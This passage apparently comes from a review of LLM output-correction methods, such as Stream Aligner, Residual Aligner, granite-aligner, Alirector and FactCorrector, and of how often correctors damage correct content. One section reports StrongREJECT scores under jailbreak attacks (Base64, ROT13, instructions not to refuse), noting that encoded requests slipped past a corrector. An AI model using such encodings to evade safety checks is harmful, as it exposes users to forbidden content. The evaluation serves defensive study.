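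They attribute the later fall in helpfulness to answers becoming too wordy. This is plausible, because the judge was instructed to watch for verbose and redundant text, and an annotator who "improves" a neutral sentence by repeating earlier advice teaches the corrector to pad. The poor early harmlessness scores may have a related cause. Llama2-70B-Chat was very cautious, and in both published conversation examples the annotator replaced a refusal with advice, which can make an answer look more helpful but less safe.

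The jumps in harmlessness are harder to explain. The net rate goes from −32.7% to +9.7% and back to −23.1% in three successive rounds, yet the test set had 700 questions, which would put the standard error of each rate below four points. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation methods. Another possible reason is that some rounds had far fewer than 700 usable verdicts. With 700 comparisons, a net rate must be a multiple of one seventh of a point, and no such multiple rounds to 41.2%, 63.2% or 22.2%, so at least some rounds had a different number. If it was only a few dozen, swings of this size would be ordinary noise, and the +36.0% in the abstracts would be very uncertain.

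According to Lou and colleagues, the output is still short in the early rounds, so the answer they scored after three rounds seems to have been only the few sentences written by then. In use, the loop would run until the answer was complete. If most answers are still growing at round 10, letting the loop finish would give a helpfulness figure closer to +9.9% than to +41.2%, and lower than Aligner's. A developer could stop at round 7 instead, but choosing the stopping point from the test results makes those results overstate performance on new questions.

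### Three and a half points in mathematics

The mathematics test used 700 questions drawn at random from MATH's test set. Lou and colleagues report in the conference version that Llama3-70B-Instruct alone had an accuracy of 47.14%, which is 330 correct answers. Applying a corrector with 8 billion parameters to its outputs raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or 24 to 25 more correct answers.

Whether chance could produce that gain depends on how many answers changed. If the corrected and uncorrected answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, and a 95% interval would run from about −1.7 to +8.7. But both sets answer the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. If the loop fixed 25 answers and broke none, the gain is very unlikely to be luck. If it fixed 105 and broke 80, the net gain is the same, but the interval runs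 from about −0.2 to +7.4 and so includes zero. Many changes are quite possible, since the upstream model writes a new solution from the first altered sentence onwards. Telling these cases apart would require a count of fixes and breaks.

Accuracy rose with every round, which Lou and colleagues take as a sign that the method suits reasoning. Part of this rise must come from finishing the solution, because a solution cut off after two sentences usually contains no final answer and counts as wrong, even if those sentences are good. The corrected solutions became more accurate than the upstream model's own only after several rounds. The useful comparison is between finished solutions, where the improvement is 3.5 points.

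Stream Aligner raised the accuracy of the smaller upstream model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, by 5.8 points. The paper compared this with two ways of retraining the upstream model itself. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one, raised it by 0.3. On 700 questions, retraining therefore lost three or four correct answers with fine-tuning and gained about two with DPO, so neither change is distinguishable from no effect.

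All three methods started from the same prompts, but fine-tuning and DPO used whole answers, while Stream Aligner used single sentences with a correction for each. Stream Aligner also ran a second model every time it answered a question. The result suggests that sentence-level correction is a better use of this data than these two training runs were, though fine-tuning the upstream model on the corrected sentences might have done as well.

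Llama3-8B-Instruct also started from a very low accuracy in that comparison, 13.75% without correction in the conference version. At that level, a corrector raises accuracy as long as its fix rate is more than about 16% of its break rate. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which starts at 47.14%, the fix rate has to be more than about 89% of the break rate. A gain of 5.8 points on the smaller model is therefore weaker evidence of careful correction than it appears. The 13.75% baseline must also come from a number of questions other than 700, because 13.75% of 700 is not a whole number.

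### Which models were paired

The preprint is inconsistent about which corrector was paired with which upstream model. A figure caption pairs the 8-billion-parameter corrector with Llama3-8B-Instruct, while the text pairs a 2-billion-parameter corrector with that model and the 8-billion one with Llama3-70B-Instruct. Lou and colleagues changed the caption in the conference version to match the text, so the text is probably right. The pairing matters because a corrector as large as the upstream model could simply know more mathematics than a small one. When they varied the size of the corrector used with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the gain was 11.3 points with 8 billion parameters and 6.1 with 2 billion.

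The paper has other inconsistencies. The set-up description lists two Llama 3 models as the upstream models, but the conversation results are for Llama2-70B-Chat. It also says that the 2-billion-parameter corrector is based on Google's Gemma 1.1, but a later comparison lists a "Llama3.2-2B-Instruct", a size that Meta did not release. The promised results on summarising are missing, and the maximum "win rate" of 19.0% cited for mathematics matches neither the largest gain nor the larger model's accuracy. These problems don't show that the main results are wrong, but anyone trying to reproduce them would have to guess the configuration.

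### Waiting time and other costs

A user of Aligner sees nothing until the upstream model has written a complete draft, whereas Stream Aligner can show the first sentence as soon as the corrector has processed it. In a timing test by Lou and colleagues, Stream Aligner took a tenth as long as Aligner to produce its first token and 0.80 times as long per token. They attribute the per-token saving to the small corrector writing more of the text.

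Less time per token doesn't always mean less time per answer. If each token takes 0.80 times as long, an answer that is 25% longer takes the same total time as before, and Lou and colleagues found wordiness in the later rounds. The ten-fold difference is a more reliable advantage because it follows from the design. It should also grow with the length of the answer, since Aligner has to wait for the whole draft and Stream Aligner only for one sentence.

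Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the method still adds computation to every answer and needs high-quality training data. They also acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, and that small correctors struggle with very difficult questions unlike those in training. That weakness is serious for a system meant to correct much stronger models, because difficult questions are the ones those models are most likely to get wrong.

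### Reweighting words instead of rewriting sentences

Another way to intervene during generation is to influence the upstream model's choice of each word. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describe such a system, the Residual Alignment Model. It pairs a large upstream model with a small one called the Residual Aligner. The small model never reads a draft. It reads the question and the text so far, and assigns its own probability to each possible next token. The system multiplies the two models' probabilities:

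P(next token) = P_upstream(next token) × Q(next token) / Z

Q is the Residual Aligner's probability, and Z is whatever number makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose that at some point in the Moon answer, the upstream model gives "shadow" a probability of 0.7 and "sunlit" 0.3, while the Residual Aligner gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.14 for "shadow" and 0.24 for "sunlit". Dividing each product by their sum raises the probability of "sunlit" from 0.3 to 0.63.

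In practice, the system draws several candidate tokens from the upstream model, weights each by Q, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The output is therefore limited to what the upstream model might have written. If "sunlit" is never among the candidates, the Residual Aligner can't insert it, whereas Stream Aligner can write any sentence. This limit protects the answer's fluency, but the method can't repair an error when the upstream model assigns the right words almost no probability.

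For Residual Aligners with fewer than 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues also measure how far the Residual Aligner's probabilities are from the upstream model's at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. If the divergence is above 0.1, the system uses the upstream model's choice. When one model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is about 0.08, just inside the limit. In the Moon example it is about 0.58, so the rule would cancel the correction. Liu and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign that the small model has gone wrong, but a large gap is also to be expected where the upstream model is making a mistake. The rule keeps corrections small and guards against damage, but it probably also prevents some repairs.

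The method's theoretical justification is weaker than it looks. The training loss rewards the Residual Aligner for giving high probability to good answers and low probability to the upstream model's own answers. Aligner's loss was an upper bound on the combined system's fine-tuning loss, but the Residual Aligner's loss is derived from a lower bound, and reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuning loss falls.

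Multiplying two models' probabilities token by token is not generally equivalent to multiplying them over whole answers, although Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it is. Their proof treats the total used to normalize each step as independent of the earlier tokens. Suppose both models are evenly split between A and B as the first word. After A, both are certain of the second word, and after B, both are evenly split between two words. The token-by-token rule starts with A half the time. Over whole answers, the one beginning with A has a weight of 0.25 and the two beginning with B have 0.0625 each, so A should come first two thirds of the time. The experiments used the token-by-token rule, so the error in the proof does not affect their results, but the derivation does not fully explain them.

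In those experiments, a Residual Aligner with 1 billion parameters worked behind Llama 3.1 8B, and one with 3 billion behind Qwen2.5 14B. Aligners of the same sizes served as the comparison. These are GPT-4's verdicts, as length-adjusted win rates against reference answers:

| Upstream model and test | Alone | With Aligner | With Residual Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, general instructions | 8.6% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
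| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned, general instructions | 17.5% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 8B after DPO, helpfulness | 68.0% | 55.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 8B after DPO, harmlessness | 73.1% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 14B after DPO, helpfulness | 74.5% | 60.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 14B after DPO, harmlessness | 71.4% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

The Residual Aligner improved every row, though several gains are small. The helpfulness and harmlessness tests had 300 questions each, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for a single win rate near 75%. Qwen's 0.9-point gain in helpfulness could easily be chance.

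Aligner made the results worse in every row, which fits the arithmetic of correcting a well-trained model. However, the test put Aligner at a disadvantage. For the helpfulness and harmlessness rows, it was trained on pairs from a preference dataset, with the rejected answer as the draft and the chosen answer as the target. The chosen answer was not a revision of the rejected one, so these pairs did little to teach the corrector to copy text from the draft. Ji and colleagues had trained their corrector on edited drafts. Liu and colleagues also point out that the corrector learned from rejected answers but was then given whatever the upstream model wrote, including good answers.

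Length is less of a worry with the Residual Aligner than it was with Stream Aligner. On helpfulness questions, the Residual Aligner increased Llama's average output length from 230 to 247. Controlled decoding, a rival method that steers generation with a learned score for the unfinished answer, increased it to 310. The comparison of the two methods' quality appears to contain a copying error, because its helpfulness column repeats the Residual Aligner's scores from the summarising test, 65.11% and 52.13%. The main results give the Residual Aligner a length-adjusted win rate of 59.96%, only slightly above controlled decoding's 58.08%.

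The Residual Aligner also starts quickly. With a 126-token prompt, it produced its first token in 0.31 seconds, compared with 10.14 seconds for Aligner and 0.022 seconds for the fine-tuned Llama model alone. But this speed depends on close access to the upstream model. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many pairings, even Llama 2 with Llama 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use with closed commercial models, whose vocabularies are often unknown. Stream Aligner avoids this restriction by passing ordinary sentences between the models.

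### When the user has already read the mistake

Stream Aligner holds each sentence back until the corrector has approved or replaced it. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), by contrast, a very small model starts the answer at once, and a much larger model in the cloud takes over partway through. If the opening is wrong, the larger model has to correct text that is already part of the reply.

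By default, the larger model corrects the error openly, with a single sentence that starts with "Correction:", and then gives the full response. In a second mode, it steers away from the error with a bridging sentence of at most twelve words, and in a third, it does so with a joke. In each mode, the larger model is prompted with written instructions rather than trained as a corrector. Because the stronger model corrects the weaker one, the system avoids the main doubt about small correctors.

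In the Moon answer, an open correction would keep the sentence about the Earth's shadow and follow it with a statement that it was wrong. The correct sentences before it would stay unchanged, and the reader could see what was corrected, unlike with Stream Aligner's silent replacements. The drawback is that the answer still contains the mistake. The bridging mode makes this riskier, because a reader who misses the change of direction may believe both versions.

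## Measurements of how much correct content is left alone

Measuring how often a corrector changes good text requires drafts already labelled as good. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, a 2025 paper from IBM Research, tested three trained correctors on answers that annotators had labelled harmful or safe. The first, w2s-aligner, is the paper's name for Peking University's 7-billion-parameter Aligner. The second, ethical-aligner, also has 7 billion parameters and comes from a separate project by Ngweta and colleagues. IBM trained the third, granite-aligner, from a 2-billion-parameter instruction-following model.

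### When a copy counts as "safe"

The IBM researchers tested whether the correctors could tell harmful answers from safe ones. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, both w2s-aligner and ethical-aligner wrote a revised answer instead, so the researchers inferred a verdict from each revision. If the output closely resembled the input, they counted the verdict as safe; otherwise, they counted it as harmful. They measured resemblance with BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words, ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and they give a threshold of 0.5.

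The share of safe answers that the correctors rewrote was not reported, but it can be calculated from the other figures. On the SafeRLHF dataset, with BLEU as the measure, w2s-aligner had a recall of 0.870, a precision of 0.595 and an accuracy of 0.639. Recall is the share of harmful answers that it rewrote, precision is the share of its rewrites that were of harmful answers, and accuracy is the share of all answers that it was right to rewrite or leave alone. These figures imply that about half the answers were harmful. Out of 1,000 answers, w2s-aligner would therefore have rewritten 435 of the 500 harmful ones. At a precision of 0.595, it would have made 731 rewrites in total, so it would also have rewritten 296 of the 500 safe answers, or 59%.

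The same calculation gives these shares for three datasets. For granite-aligner, which does give a verdict, they are the answers it called harmful.

| Dataset | Corrector | Harmful answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | w2s-aligner | 87% | 59% |
| SafeRLHF | ethical-aligner | 99% | 98% |
| SafeRLHF | granite-aligner | 77% | 24% |
| BeaverTails | w2s-aligner | 85% | 31% |
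| BeaverTails | ethical-aligner | 99% | over 99% |
| BeaverTails | granite-aligner | 67% | 8% |
| XSTest responses | w2s-aligner | 90% | 22% |
| XSTest responses | ethical-aligner | 99% | 99% |
| XSTest responses | granite-aligner | 78% | 2% |

Ethical-aligner rewrote almost every answer, so its rewrites don't indicate which answers were harmful. W2s-aligner did distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, but how well depends on the metric used to detect rewriting. On SafeRLHF, it rewrote 59% of safe answers as measured by BLEU, 55% by ROUGE-2 and 48% by ROUGE-L.

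Only heavy rewriting affects these shares. If a corrector changed one correct figure in a long answer, the score would stay far above the threshold and the answer would count as left alone. For example, replacing "once a month" with "once a year" in the Moon answer would introduce an error but barely lower the score.

A heavy rewrite of a safe answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A safe answer can be unhelpful or false, and w2s-aligner is prompted to make the answer "more helpful and harmless". The IBM researchers justify their method by noting that both correctors learned to reproduce safe inputs unchanged. But Ji and colleagues' rule for their training data was to leave drafts unchanged if they were helpful and honest as well as harmless. The BeaverTails answers came from Alpaca-7B, a weak model whose safe answers often leave room for improvement.

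The 59% figure is the rate of rewriting, and the break rate could be much lower. But if one in ten of those rewrites spoiled a correct answer, the break rate would be about 6%. When 95% of drafts are right, even fixing every wrong draft would not make up for that.

### Asking for a verdict first

The granite-aligner model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer is harmful, then corrects the answer if it said "Yes" and repeats it otherwise. It flagged far fewer safe answers as harmful than w2s-aligner did, but it also missed more harmful ones. On BeaverTails, it missed 33% of harmful answers, while w2s-aligner missed 15%.

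A model did not need correction training to detect harm. Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, a general model from the same family as granite-aligner, flagged 84% of harmful answers and 27% of safe ones on SafeRLHF when simply asked for a verdict. It is four times the size of granite-aligner, though, so training may have made up for the smaller model's lower capacity.

Even granite-aligner's lower rates could mean a lot of needless rewriting in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 were harmful, granite-aligner would correct about eight of them and rewrite 238 safe answers at its SafeRLHF rates. At its XSTest rates, it would still correct about eight but rewrite only 16 safe answers. The rate of needless rewriting differs more between these datasets than between most correctors.

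To compare quality, the IBM researchers had each corrector revise answers from three base models, which predict text but aren't trained to follow instructions. Three reward models then scored each draft and its revision, and the majority decided which was better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, revisions by ethical-aligner won only 17% of comparisons, which is direct evidence that heavy rewriting can make answers worse. Revisions by w2s-aligner won 79%, which suggests that much of its rewriting was useful, at least on poor drafts like these.

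Granite-aligner's win rate on the same questions was 95%, but that may not be comparable with w2s-aligner's. A copied answer only ties with its draft, so either Granite-aligner rewrote nearly every answer or the researchers left its copies out of the count. The second seems more likely, because few answers to questions about misconceptions are harmful. If so, Granite-aligner's win rate covers only the answers it corrected, while w2s-aligner's also includes safe answers that it rewrote.

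In the timing tests, granite-aligner took 11 to 14 seconds for a batch of 16 prompts, compared with 19 to 22 for w2s-aligner, and used about 13 gigabytes of memory instead of 38. Its smaller size explains much of this. The design could also let software save more time by returning the draft as soon as the model outputs "No". This would guarantee an exact copy, whereas a model that retypes the answer might change it.

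The drawback of a verdict shows up under attack. StrongREJECT, a test of 313 forbidden requests, scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). These are the average scores for a Mistral base model, with and without each corrector:

| Attack | No corrector | w2s-aligner | ethical-aligner | granite-aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.142 |
| Base64 encoding | 0.214 | 0.139 | 0.072 | 0.214 |
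| ROT13 letter shift | 0.228 | 0.055 | 0.021 | 0.228 |
| Instruction not to refuse | 0.216 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.110 |
| Imposed writing style | 0.119 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.116 |

When the request was encoded, granite-aligner did not change the score, and the same happened with the Llama base model. Granite-aligner probably failed to recognise the encoded exchanges as harmful and copied the answers. Ethical-aligner did well because it rewrites everything it receives, which is also why it damaged good answers. A developer who wants safe answers left alone therefore gives up some protection against harm that the detector misses.

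### Edits that match a reference

Researchers can measure needless changes more precisely in grammar correction, because human experts supply the edits each sentence needs. Comparing whole sentences works badly. As *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) explains, most words in a corrected sentence are copied from the original, so even a poor correction looks very similar to the reference. A program called ERRANT instead extracts the individual edits from the system's output and from the reference, then compares the two lists.

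Precision is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the system made. The usual summary is

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3 has an F0.5 score of 0.50. With the two values swapped, it scores 0.33. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, would give both systems 0.40. F0.5 favours precision because a writer can live with a missed error but may not notice one that the system introduces. This weighting suits text that is mostly correct to begin with.

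*Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022) reports an extreme case in which judging models by recall alone would favor the less precise one. On translations for a sportswear company, a model trained to translate made 31.4% of the edits that human reviewers had made, but only 3.3% of its own edits matched theirs. A model trained to correct translations made 9.4% of the reviewers' edits, with a precision of 57.4%. Its F0.5 score was 28.4, against 4.0 for the translation model.

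A system can have low precision because it changes correct text or because it finds real errors and repairs them wrongly. Precision treats both kinds of edit alike, although only the first puts correct content at risk. *CLEME2.0* (2024) counts them separately. Across the twelve systems in one of its comparisons, 5,611 of 8,263 unmatched edits (about 68%) changed text that needed no correction, and the rest were failed repairs.

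Precision can also count a good edit as a mistake if the reference corrects the sentence differently. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by comparing how edits change the sentence's meaning. It represents each edit as the difference between a model's numerical representations of the sentence with and without that edit, then matches similar edits between the corrector's output and the reference. This method did better than the usual edit-by-edit scores on the SEEDA dataset, especially for sentences with many edits.

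### Checking a correction against the original sentence

In *Alirector*, Yang and Quan (2024) tried to reduce needless edits in Chinese grammar correction. They trained a corrector in the ordinary way and had it write a first correction of each sentence. They then trained a second model to produce the reference version from the original sentence and the first correction. This required keeping the good edits and restoring any correct text the corrector had changed. Yang and Quan call the second model an alignment model because it compares two texts, not in the sense of alignment with human values.

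Running two models for every sentence is slow, so they trained the corrector to imitate the second model, and only the corrector runs after training. Its loss included an added penalty for assigning word probabilities that differed from the second model's. They trained two versions of the second model, one reading the original sentence first and the other reading the correction first, and used both as teachers.

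With Baichuan2-7B, an open Chinese model from 2023, the method cut over-corrections on a test set of native speakers' sentences from 462 to 366, while missed errors fell from 806 to 784. The precision and recall figures show that "over-corrections" here means all edits that don't match the reference, including failed repairs. They also imply that matching edits rose from about 496 to 517, even though the corrector made about 75 fewer edits in total.

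To find where the improvement came from, Yang and Quan trained the second model without the original sentence, giving it two copies of the first correction instead. On a second test set, the final corrector's precision fell from 66.0% to 60.0%, while its recall rose from 45.9% to 49.5%. When they removed the first correction and gave the model two copies of the original sentence, precision was nearly unchanged at 66.1% and recall fell to 41.8%. So the original sentence seems to protect correct text, and the first correction helps the model find more errors.

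The effect was smaller on sentences written by learners of Chinese, where precision rose only from 51.7% to 52.3% and recall fell slightly. Yang and Quan suggest that learners' errors are less common and therefore harder for a model to learn.

### Gain per edit in translation

A translation usually has many good versions, so matching a list of reference edits would be too strict. For its 2025 task on correcting translation errors, WMT (2025), the annual machine translation conference, instead measured how much the correction improved a quality score. Systems received a source sentence, a machine translation, a quality score and a list of suspected errors with their positions. The main measure was the change in COMET, a score from a model that estimates translation quality:

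ΔCOMET = COMET(source, corrected translation) − COMET(source, original translation)

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The corrector should change the pronoun, the language named and the punctuation, and keep "don't speak".

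ΔCOMET doesn't show whether a system made a few changes or rewrote the translation from scratch, so the organisers also considered a Gain-to-Edit Ratio. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) computes such a ratio by dividing ΔCOMET by the Translation Edit Rate, the number of word-level edits between the two versions relative to the sentence's length. An improvement of 0.02 scores 0.2 if the edit rate is 0.1, but only 0.04 if the edit rate is 0.5.

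The ratio works less well for harmful edits. If a correction lowers COMET by 0.02, it scores −0.2 when the edit is small and −0.04 when it is large. The larger edit gets the better score even though it changes more text and does the same harm. The ratio is also undefined for sentences that the system leaves unchanged, so it doesn't reward the system for leaving them alone.

In the speech translation system's most active setting, which changed 580 of 1,012 sentences, the median ratio was +0.0048 and the mean was −0.0019. Some edits must have made the translations worse, because the mean is negative. The paper attributes the gap between the median and the mean to a minority of large edits with little gain, but such edits would still score just above zero and couldn't make the mean negative on their own.

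Lavie and colleagues concluded that systems had difficulty making minimal edits even when given quality information. Newer models still have this problem. *In the Blind* (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit translations that were already mostly correct. The model rewrote 99.5% of documents when the prompt included quality scores and 99.9% when the prompt also marked suspected errors. The typical rewritten document's similarity to its input was only 0.56 to 0.59.

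These rewrites also lost content. The paper tracks "content anchors", details such as numbers that a translation should carry over. The translations preserved 86.3% of them before editing, 83.9% after editing with scores and 83.4% after editing with marked errors. Marking a suspected error seems to have led GPT-5.5 to change correct details.

A stricter prompt raised anchor preservation to 0.911, higher than in the unedited translations. The prompt told the model to make minimal edits, treat the quality scores as unreliable hints, and check that the text was in the right language. Because the prompt changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the request for minimal edits contributed.

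### Facts that survive a correction

Editors of factual text usually lack reference edits too. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, proposed measuring preservation directly from the draft and the revision. Annotators first decide whether the revision fully keeps the draft's original intent, which scores 1 if it does and 0 if not. The second part uses the same character-level edit distance that Ji and colleagues used to study Aligner's rewriting:

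preservation = intent × max(1 − distance / length of draft, 0)

In one of the paper's examples, a 170-character passage about the nose says that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. A source gives the interval as two hours. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven single-character changes, so preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96, if the edit keeps the passage's intent.

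A corrector could get a perfect preservation score by copying the draft unchanged, including every error. Gao and colleagues therefore combine preservation with attribution, the share of sentences that the retrieved evidence supports, by taking their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. A corrector that replaced the draft with a passage from its source would score low because it would have perfect attribution but almost no preservation.

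The preservation score doesn't separate needed changes from needless ones, because it doesn't account for which parts of the draft were true. Correcting a long false explanation lowers the score just as much as paraphrasing a long true one. Attribution doesn't establish that a claim is true, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because the source supporting it can be wrong.

RARR limits its edits in two ways. It generates questions about the passage, searches the web for each, and edits only if a language model judges that the passage and the evidence give different answers. It also rejects any single edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. Gao and colleagues report that RARR preserved far more of the original than earlier editing models while improving attribution.

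### FactCorrector and the claims it drops

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues counted surviving facts directly in a user study of FactCorrector, their pipeline of a critic and a rewriting model. Annotators checked what happened to the individual claims in 30 answers, which had an average of 4.4 correct claims and 2.3 incorrect ones each.

| Claim in the draft | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Corrected | 67.4% |
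| Incorrect | Not adequately corrected | 26.4% |
| Correct | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Correct | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Correct | Not preserved | 27.7% |

Most of the small remainder is invalid claims. At these rates, correcting an average answer repairs about 1.6 errors and loses about 1.2 correct claims. The sample is small and the results varied widely between answers, but this is a substantial loss for a method that improves factual precision on the same kind of question.

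Factual precision can rise while correct content disappears. An answer with four true claims and two false ones has a precision of 0.67, and deleting both false claims and one true one raises it to 1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also report a form of recall that compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target. It doesn't detect the loss either, because a new true claim offsets a deleted one. In their tests with Mixtral, the average answer grew from 8 claims to 15 after correction.

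Part of the loss may come from FactCorrector's design, which sends unverified claims to the rewriting model along with the false ones. In the paper's worked example, it marks an unverified claim for removal. A true claim can therefore disappear if the search finds no evidence for it. Removing such claims may be sensible in medicine, where an unsupported statement can do harm, but it makes preservation worse.

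In another test, any change of meaning counted as an error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues took 100 true claims and gave the correctors two passages for each, one supporting the claim and one contradicting it. They then used a separate model, DeepSeek-3.2, to check whether each output kept the original meaning. The rival method RAC corrects each claim using only the passages retrieved for it.

| Model running the corrector | FactCorrector | RAC | Prompt without evidence |
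|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 97% | 84% | 40% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87% | 87% | 30% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 78% | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 89% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 77% | 17% |

With Llama 3.3, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 40 claims that needed no correction, compared with only three for the smallest model, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily leave more correct claims alone. The planted misinformation makes this test harder than ordinary editing, and the judge may have counted harmless additions as changes of meaning. Such miscounting may explain much of the poor result for prompting without evidence, since a model asked to improve a one-sentence claim is likely to expand it.

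Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested FactCorrector on answers to history questions that were already accurate. Factual precision rose from 0.89 to 0.92 with Llama 3.3 and from 0.84 to 0.87 with Mixtral. CRITIC, a competing method, lowered it to 0.87 and 0.77, respectively. However, FactCorrector keeps a revision only if its own critic scores it higher for precision than the previous version, and the same critic produced the final scores, so FactCorrector should rarely lower its own score. An assessor not involved in the correction would give stronger evidence.

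The scores also depend heavily on which model the critic uses. The same original history answers scored 0.89 with Llama and 0.69 with GPT-OSS.

The paper also includes a trained corrector, a 5-billion-parameter Granite model with an adapter fine-tuned on FactCorrector's output. It corrects an answer in one pass. On new questions like those in its training data, it improved precision under all four assessors. On the accurate history answers, precision fell under three assessors and stayed level under the fourth. The largest drop, under GPT-OSS, was equivalent to a fall from 0.69 to about 0.52. Annotators found many correct claims missing from the revisions used to train this corrector, so it may have learned to drop correct claims too.

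### Which remedies are selective

Making a corrector edit less protects some correct content but also leaves some errors in place. It helps overall only if it prevents more breaks than fixes. The corrector in the earlier example, with a fix rate of 0.40 and a break rate of 0.05, fixes as many drafts as it breaks when 88.9% of drafts are right. Discarding half its edits at random halves both rates and leaves that threshold unchanged. If a checker instead lets through 80% of the fixes and blocks 80% of the breaks, the rates become 0.32 and 0.01, and the threshold rises to 97%.

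Copying practice is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs only examples in which the target repeats the draft. The evidence that it makes a corrector more selective is weak. Aligner's copying warm-up helped modestly, but when Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right to one of their training sets, the model stopped fixing anything. A related method in grammar correction builds copying into the model. In Yang and Quan's tests, it sometimes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. For one model, it raised precision by about one point and lowered recall by three.

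Detecting flaws before rewriting preserves more correct content, provided the detector is good. Granite-aligner flagged about a quarter as many safe BeaverTails answers as w2s-aligner and still caught about four fifths as many harmful ones, though the verdict is not the only difference between the two. The type of flag also matters. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) found that predictions of a whole sentence's quality slightly worsened correction, while predictions about individual words brought a small but significant gain. Word-level flags show the corrector what to leave alone, but they can also mislead it, as the marked errors misled GPT-5.5. The corrector therefore needs some freedom to reject a flag.

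Limits on edit size are simple to apply and require no extra model, but an edit's size doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. RARR's 50-character limit would block a needless rewrite of a paragraph. It would also allow a change from a correct date to a wrong one, and it might block a two-sentence correction of a false explanation. Such a limit suits factual slips better than errors of reasoning or tone.

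A second model can review how edits change the text. Alirector provides the best evidence that this review is selective, because matching edits rose and unmatched edits fell with the same base model before and after. Its second model can restore one phrase to its original wording while keeping a repair elsewhere. FactCorrector's rule accepts or rejects a whole revision, so a revision that fixes three claims and spoils one will pass.

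Review can take a lot of computation. FactCorrector's critic compares every claim with every retrieved passage, so an answer with eight claims and three distinct passages for each needs 192 comparisons by a language model, and the revised answer needs checking again. Alirector uses its second model only during training, so it takes less computation to run. However, the corrector then relies entirely on its training to leave correct text alone, and nothing checks its edits on a new kind of text.

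## Tests of whether correction draws out unstated knowledge

Lou and colleagues argue that Stream Aligner relies mainly on knowledge already in the upstream model. Counting the claims that survive a correction can't test this, because it doesn't show where the new claims came from.

### Two explanations for the same gain

Lou and colleagues argue that Aligner's results depend heavily on the corrector's own ability, because it revises a finished answer and has to write the better version by itself. In Stream Aligner, the upstream model goes on writing after each repair, so if the corrector removes a small mistake, the upstream model can write most of the rest. They call this "eliciting more correct latent knowledge" and say that it makes the system less dependent on the corrector's size.

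Their algebra problem fits this account, because the corrector mainly renamed the coefficients and the upstream model did the rest. The base-12 problem from their training data fits poorly, because the corrected sentence already contained the right total and the upstream model only had to divide.

The rival explanation is that the corrector supplies what it learned from stronger models. It trained on thousands of corrections written by GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, and may have picked up methods from them that Llama3-8B-Instruct lacks. It also has whatever it learned before that training.

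The loop gives the corrector many chances to do this, because the corrector writes every sentence that enters the prefix, even when it only copies a draft. The upstream model's knowledge can reach the answer only through the parts of its drafts that the corrector copies or adapts. Lou and colleagues explain Stream Aligner's speed by saying that the small corrector writes more of the text. This explanation weakens their claim about elicitation to the extent that the text isn't copied.

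### What the size comparisons show

The main evidence for elicitation is a set of mathematics tests with correctors of different sizes:

| Upstream model | Corrector | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion parameters | 11.3 points |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2 billion | 6.1 points |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 3.6 points after 15 rounds |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8 billion | 3.5 points |

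A corrector with 0.5 billion parameters also improved Llama3-8B-Instruct. Five more rounds raised the 70-billion-parameter corrector's gain to as much as 4.1 points. Lou and colleagues reason that most of the knowledge must come from the upstream model, because large and small correctors differ greatly in ability but produce similar gains.

However, the larger corrector improved Llama3-8B-Instruct nearly twice as much as the smaller one did. The rival account predicts this, but it doesn't refute the elicitation account, since a larger corrector could also be better at spotting the mistakes that hold the upstream model back.

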